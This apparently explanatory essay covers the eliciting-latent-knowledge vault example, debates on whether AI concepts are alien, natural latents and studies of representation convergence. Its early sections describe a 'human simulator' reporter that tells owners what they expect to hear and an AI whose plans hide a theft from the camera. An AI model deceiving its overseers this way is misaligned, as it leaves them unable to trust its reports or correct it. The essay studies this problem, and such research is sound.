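| The vault stops a thief | Yes | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | No | No | "No" | "No" |
| A thief clumsily tapes a photograph over the camera | No | No | "No" | "No" |
| A thief alters the camera's signal without a trace | No | Yes | "No" | "Yes" |

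The owners can only train the reporter on cases like the first three, because they would label the last one wrongly. Both reporters give the same answers in those three cases, so the training doesn't favour the translator. If people sometimes make mistakes, the training favours the simulator. Suppose they mislabel 5 videos out of 1,000. The translator's answers then differ from 5 of the labels, while the simulator's match all of them because it makes the same mistakes as people.

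A human simulator can mislead people without intending to. A shared language doesn't prevent this, because the simulator may speak perfect English and know exactly what people mean by "diamond". People caught the mistakes of Chai and colleagues' robot more easily when it described what it saw, but a human simulator would tell them just what they expected to hear.

### Attempts to separate the two reporters

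Christiano and colleagues look for a better training method by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a method, and a "breaker" tries to think of a case where that method would still produce a bad reporter.

For example, one person could operate the vault, try to fool the others and then label the video truthfully. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would get some answers wrong. But the reporter could instead imitate a more careful observer, who checks for every trick a person might think of. It would do well in training and still miss a trick based on physics that nobody knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but explaining knowledge to people may take more computation than training a network to use it, so the vault's AI could still use physics that people haven't learned.

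The builder could also penalise complicated reporters, since the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason and the translator needs only a kind of dictionary. However, the dictionary gets longer as the two ontologies become more different. If the predictor keeps track of atoms, even "how many people are in the room" takes a long definition, and at some point the dictionary will be longer than the model of human reasoning.

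A more promising check compares answers to nearly identical situations. If a reporter reveals tampering only when people could have spotted it themselves, that pattern shows it is a simulator. To avoid detection, a simulator would have to process many other situations before each answer, which would require more computation.

These counterexamples show only that a method could fail. Christiano and colleagues deliberately judge methods by the worst case because they fear that people will get little warning before AI systems can outsmart people. They also think it plausible that ordinary training would produce a translator, since the predictor already has to understand the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer.

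### A translation too long to fit

In the vault example, a correct translation exists, and the difficulty is getting the AI to use it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth considers an extreme case in which the AI has no faithful translation of human concepts. One reason could be that the translation would be too long to fit inside the system. Wentworth's title refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who had called the thinking of AI systems "utterly alien".

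A concept can be definite and still be too long to write down. Suppose an AI describes every object by 50 yes-or-no features, which gives 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 quadrillion, possible combinations. If a human concept applied to only some of these combinations, with no pattern that the AI's features could express, the AI would need a separate yes or no for each one. The list would take up about 140 terabytes, compared with 2 terabytes for a network with a trillion 16-bit parameters.

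Wentworth argues that such an AI could not reliably follow instructions, because it couldn't represent what the words mean. If its goal were to keep humans around, it might be satisfied with something we wouldn't call human. He calls this version oversimplified and says that, in a more realistic one, a translation exists but is so long that engineers would need great precision to instil it. He gives a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about alien concepts.

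One reply is that an AI able to predict people must model their concepts. What people say and do depends on what they count as a diamond or a theft, and language models already predict much of this behavior well. An AI that didn't represent a human concept in any form would make mistakes about the people who use that concept.

Defenders of the extreme case answer with another imaginary machine, which simulates the whole world at the level of quantum fields. It could find out what a person would call a theft by simulating that person, without having its own concept of theft. But nobody expects an AI to work this way, because it would take far too much computation. A commenter on Wentworth's post points out that predicting people takes much less computation if you treat them as having goals, so an efficient predictor would probably represent human values fairly explicitly. The reply therefore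 seems right about any concept that makes a regular difference to what people do.

### Modelling a concept and planning with it

Even so, an AI can model a concept without using it to make decisions. An anthropologist may be able to predict which foods a community considers impure, yet ignore the distinction when choosing lunch. The vault's AI may know what its owners would call a theft. But it chooses plans by how the video will look, so a theft counts against a plan only if the video would show it.

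An AI can often hold a conversation about human concepts by modelling them, even if it doesn't use them in its own decisions. Similarly, someone who asks an anthropologist which foods a culture considers impure wants a correct explanation and doesn't care whether the anthropologist avoids those foods. An instruction such as "keep the diamond safe" requires more, because the AI has to choose between plans using something close to the human concept of safety.

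Engineers could try to arrange this by having the AI choose plans that people would approve of, according to its model of people. The result depends on what the imagined people know. If they have only watched the video, the owners face the same problem as with the human simulator. If they know everything the predictor knows, they would object to the theft, but the AI would have to express that knowledge in terms people understand, which is the same translation problem.

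A person who is present can object when something goes wrong, and the AI can learn from the objection. When nobody is watching, the AI has to guess what people would have said, and nobody can correct it if it has misunderstood them.

### Which concepts are likely to differ

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Yudkowsky says he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects larger differences from human thought in concepts about actions and what things are useful for, and the largest in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. His example of the last kind is "easy to understand". An AI may have nothing like human effort, and might instead sort problems by how well each of seven methods works on them.

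*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that everyday concepts such as "dog" and "round" are unlikely to become more alien as AI improves. There may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people use, and nobody has needed to replace the concept so far. Theories are more likely to change. Physicists have replaced most of the ancient Greeks' ideas about matter, and a machine better at physics than we are would probably go on replacing ideas. The essay also predicts that AI systems will invent concepts for particular purposes, as people invented "pawn" for chess.

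Yudkowsky and the essay don't really conflict about electrons, since an AI could keep the concept and add others we lack. In the vault example, both views suggest the AI will probably have something like our concept of a diamond. It is riskier to assume the AI shares our concepts of "safe" and "tampering", because these depend on what people want and can find out.

Christiano and colleagues worry most about an AI whose internal structure people can only partly recognise. An AI that thinks in atoms would at least have concepts at a recognisable level. In large language models, they could recognise only some of the internal structure, and they thought part of it might have no short explanation.

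### Minsky's simplest machines

There are also reasons to expect different minds to arrive at the same ideas. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Minsky (1985), one of the founders of AI research, argues that we could converse with intelligent aliens if they were willing to cooperate. He starts from the limits of space, time and materials that every mind has to work within. For example, 50 features in a scene form about a quadrillion subsets. A mind that didn't group features into objects would never encounter the same thing twice, so it couldn't learn from experience. For similar reasons, he expects all intelligent beings to have symbols for objects, causes and goals.

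His other argument is the sparseness principle. It holds that when relatively simple processes produce two similar things, those things tend to be identical.

Minsky got the idea from an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow on Turing machines, which are very simple imaginary computers that read and write symbols according to a list of rules. They examined the first few thousand machines, starting with those that had the shortest lists. Some machines stopped, many erased their input, and most began repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all made a string of symbols longer by one, over and over, which is a simple form of counting. A machine that counted in a truly different way would need far more rules, so anyone who searches from the simplest machines upwards will find ordinary counting many times first.

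Arithmetic also can't be changed just a little. Someone who leaves out the number 4 and decides that 2 + 2 = 5 has to treat 5 as an even number, then 7 and 9 too, and ends up with the old numbers under new names. Someone who decides that 139 and 145 are the same number has to accept that 6 is zero and 4 + 5 = 3, which makes the numbers useless for counting objects.

Minsky also applies the principle to ordinary words. Two people might mean different things by "green" and never notice, but one of the meanings would probably be much more complicated, so both people would have learned the simpler one. Quine's linguist could use the same argument to prefer "rabbit" to "attached rabbit part".

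But what counts as simple depends on what a mind starts with. Minsky's machines all had the same basic operations, whereas a mind whose basic concepts were parts and attachments might find "rabbit" the more complicated idea.

Minsky calls his own arguments "very weak" and says they may apply only to the early stages of a mind's evolution, when it is still concerned with survival and controlling its surroundings. Sparseness must also fail at some point, because complicated ideas have many possible variations. People are also bad at judging which of their ideas are simple. Standing on two feet, for example, feels easy but takes very complex machinery in the brain. The argument is therefore convincing for numbers but much less so for "theft".

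### Two halves of a series of coin tosses

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is broader than Minsky's principle, a wide variety of minds in the same environment will tend to settle on approximately the same concepts. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, puts the number of full-time researchers working on the hypothesis at between one and ten.

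*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives some everyday evidence for the hypothesis. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have singled out most of the things it might mean before they heard it. The paper's main result is a theorem about when one agent's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's.

In the theorem, a concept is a latent variable, a quantity that a model infers but doesn't observe. Suppose Alice and Bob watch 1,000 tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, which is its probability of landing heads. Let X₁ be the results of the first 500 tosses and X₂ the results of the last 500. A latent variable Λ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

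1. Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ contains no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
2. Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The bias meets the first condition exactly. If Bob doesn't know the bias and sees 350 heads in the first half, he will expect about 350 in the second. If he knows the bias is 0.7, he will expect 350 whatever happened in the first half.

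The coin's bias approximately meets the second condition, redundancy. With a bias of 0.7, the share of heads in 500 tosses falls between 0.66 and 0.74 about 95% of the time, so both halves give nearly the same estimate. If each half were a single toss, neither would reveal much about the bias, and the condition would fail.

Whether the coin favours heads is a different latent variable. It usually meets the second condition, because each half normally reveals which side the coin favours. But it doesn't meet the first, because even if Bob knows that the coin favours heads, he will expect more heads in the second half after seeing 450 in the first half than after seeing 300.

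The theorem is that if Alice's latent is natural, Bob can work it out from any latent of his own that satisfies mediation. Bob's latent must contain all the information that the two halves share, and that includes Alice's latent, because each half reveals it. If Bob had no concept of bias and only remembered the first 500 tosses, he could still find the bias by counting the heads.

Bob's case also shows why redundancy is necessary. Because he remembers only the first half, he can recover Alice's latent only if that half determines it. The same would be true of the second half if he remembered only that.

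The translation may work in only one direction. Bob can calculate the bias from his list of tosses, but Alice can't reconstruct his list from the bias. If both have natural latents, they can translate in both directions.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version of the theorem. Their example uses two batches of 1,000 tosses of a coin, with every bias equally likely at first. They ask which side came up more often in the first batch. Someone who has seen only the second batch is uncertain about this by 0.058 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias close to 0.5. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows only the bias is uncertain by at most about 0.12 bits.

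### What different sensors do to the theorem

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and agree on how to separate the two. They may disagree about everything else. Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss agents with different sensors, but the coin example can illustrate that case.

Suppose Alice sees the coin while Bob only hears it land, and he mistakes one side for the other in one toss out of ten. If the coin's bias toward heads is 0.7, he will record heads in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of tosses. His predictions about his own record differ from Alice's predictions about the coin, so the theorem doesn't apply yet. If he knows his error rate, he can recover the bias, (0.66 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.7, and predict what Alice will see. They then agree on the observations, and the theorem applies.

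To learn his error rate, Bob needs Alice to tell him the results of some tosses. Kira's robots similarly had to look at the same objects before they could translate each other's colours. If heads and tails sound exactly alike, what Bob hears doesn't depend on the coin's bias, so he can't work out the bias from it. Different sensors therefore don't in themselves prevent communication, as long as both parties can learn to predict the same events.

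An AI that predicts better than people do violates the assumption in another way, because it and they no longer expect the same things. In the vault example, a diamond normally leaves several traces of its presence, including the camera's picture, the weight on the pedestal and what a visitor feels when touching it. After undetectable tampering, the picture no longer shows whether the diamond is there. Redundancy then fails for the camera in the situation the owners want to ask about, though it may still hold for the weight and the visitor's touch.

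The theorem also doesn't limit how long or difficult the translation is. An encrypted message can contain everything needed to recover the original, although no computer could recover it in a reasonable time. So Wentworth's too-long translation remains possible even if the theorem applies. He and Lorell add that the two agents still have to find out which words refer to which latents.

### Do neural networks converge?

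The best-known evidence for convergence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola. They proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text.

Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 pictures and their captions. For each picture and its caption, they found the 10 most similar pictures according to a vision model and the 10 most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many came from the same pairs. Two unrelated models would agree on about 1%. The overlap grew as the models became more capable, but the best score was only about 16%.

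Several studies have since examined what this overlap means. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some measures of similarity give large networks higher scores even when there is no real similarity. Networks that use longer lists of numbers look more alike by chance. Deeper networks also have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each give 900 pairs of layers, and the best of 900 will look fairly good even if the networks have nothing in common.

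To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs, so that each picture went with the wrong caption, and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, they found little convergence in measures that compare all the items at once. The models still had similar nearest neighbours for each item, but the distances to those neighbours differed between models.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that even this agreement drops when the collection grows from 1,024 items to millions. Vision and language models still agreed on broad categories but arranged the items within a category differently. For a photograph of a car, the nearest item might be another car in the same pose in a vision model, but a caption about the same model of car in a language model. But comparing the ten nearest items is a much stricter test in a larger collection, because ten items are 0.001%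 of a million and about 1% of 1,024. When the researchers compared the nearest 1% in both collections, agreement remained stable.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) looked for agreement on a larger scale. The researchers connected all the items in each model into a tree with the smallest possible total length, then counted the links that two trees had in common. Larger models shared more links, but the trend weakened when the links also had to be similar in length.

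Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree largely because some of their tests are stricter than others. They show that every such tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, and that these links made up about 88% of the links the trees shared. The measure used by You and colleagues therefore mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour test. Shi and colleagues also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a real trend when researchers apply it to the best pair of layers. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, the trend didn't reverse, so they consider it an open question whether models converge on more than neighbours.

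The best-supported finding is that capable models agree on which things are roughly alike, which is useful for talking about categories such as dogs and cars. There is much weaker evidence that they agree on distinctions within what looks like a single category, such as the difference between a diamond and a convincing fake.

Researchers also disagree about why models converge. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained networks with random settings were more alike than trained ones. Trained models were most alike on problems they failed to solve. The study attributes these similarities to similar designs and similar text rather than a common model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that a model's ability is linked to its similarity to other models only under the nearest-neighbour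 measure.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence between models, since models may also share accidental correlations. This objection matters less for communication, because two partners who have the same mistaken idea of a whale can still understand each other when they talk about whales.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), by Rishi Jha and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence for translation. Language models represent texts as lists of numbers called embeddings. The team's program learned to translate one model's embeddings into another's without seeing the same text in both forms. Its training favored translations that resembled the second model's embeddings, kept similar texts similar, and led back to the original embeddings when reversed. The results were close to the embeddings the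 second model would have produced from the same texts.

Goldwasser and colleagues' Welsh example worked for a similar reason, because there are few ways to match one irregular structure to another. But all the models in Jha and colleagues' study had learned from human-written text.

### Photographs, captions and other senses

Nearly all of this evidence comes from what people wrote, photographed or captioned. A photograph usually records light that people can see, from a place where someone stood, and shows something they thought worth photographing. The caption mentions what a person noticed in it. If a vision model and a language model agree, they may both have learned what people pay attention to as well as what the world is like. Their agreement is a good reason to expect language models to share many of our concepts, but a poor reason to expect the same of a machine that learns from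 radar echoes or magnetic fields without human labels.

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) predicts that such a machine's representations would differ from ours. It holds that a system's representations depend on what it can sense, understand and act upon, so two systems converge only as far as they face the same constraints. AlphaZero fits this prediction fairly well, since it played chess with the same rules and aims as people and shared many of their concepts. Ochiai and colleagues' agents fit it too, since they understood each other less well the more their visual networks differed. But neither case tests the effect of different senses, such as smell or the detection of magnetic fields, because the agents' networks all learned from images and chess requires neither sense.

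A better test would record the same few thousand places with a camera and with a sensor that has no human counterpart, such as a magnetometer. A machine would choose the places at random, so that human interests didn't affect the selection. Researchers would then train networks of increasing size on each kind of recording and compare each place's nearest neighbours in the networks' representations, using layers chosen in advance and shuffled pairs as a baseline. If the overlap kept growing as the networks got larger, that would support convergence across senses. If it levelled off early, and sooner for sensors with less in common, the Umwelt hypothesis would be more plausible.
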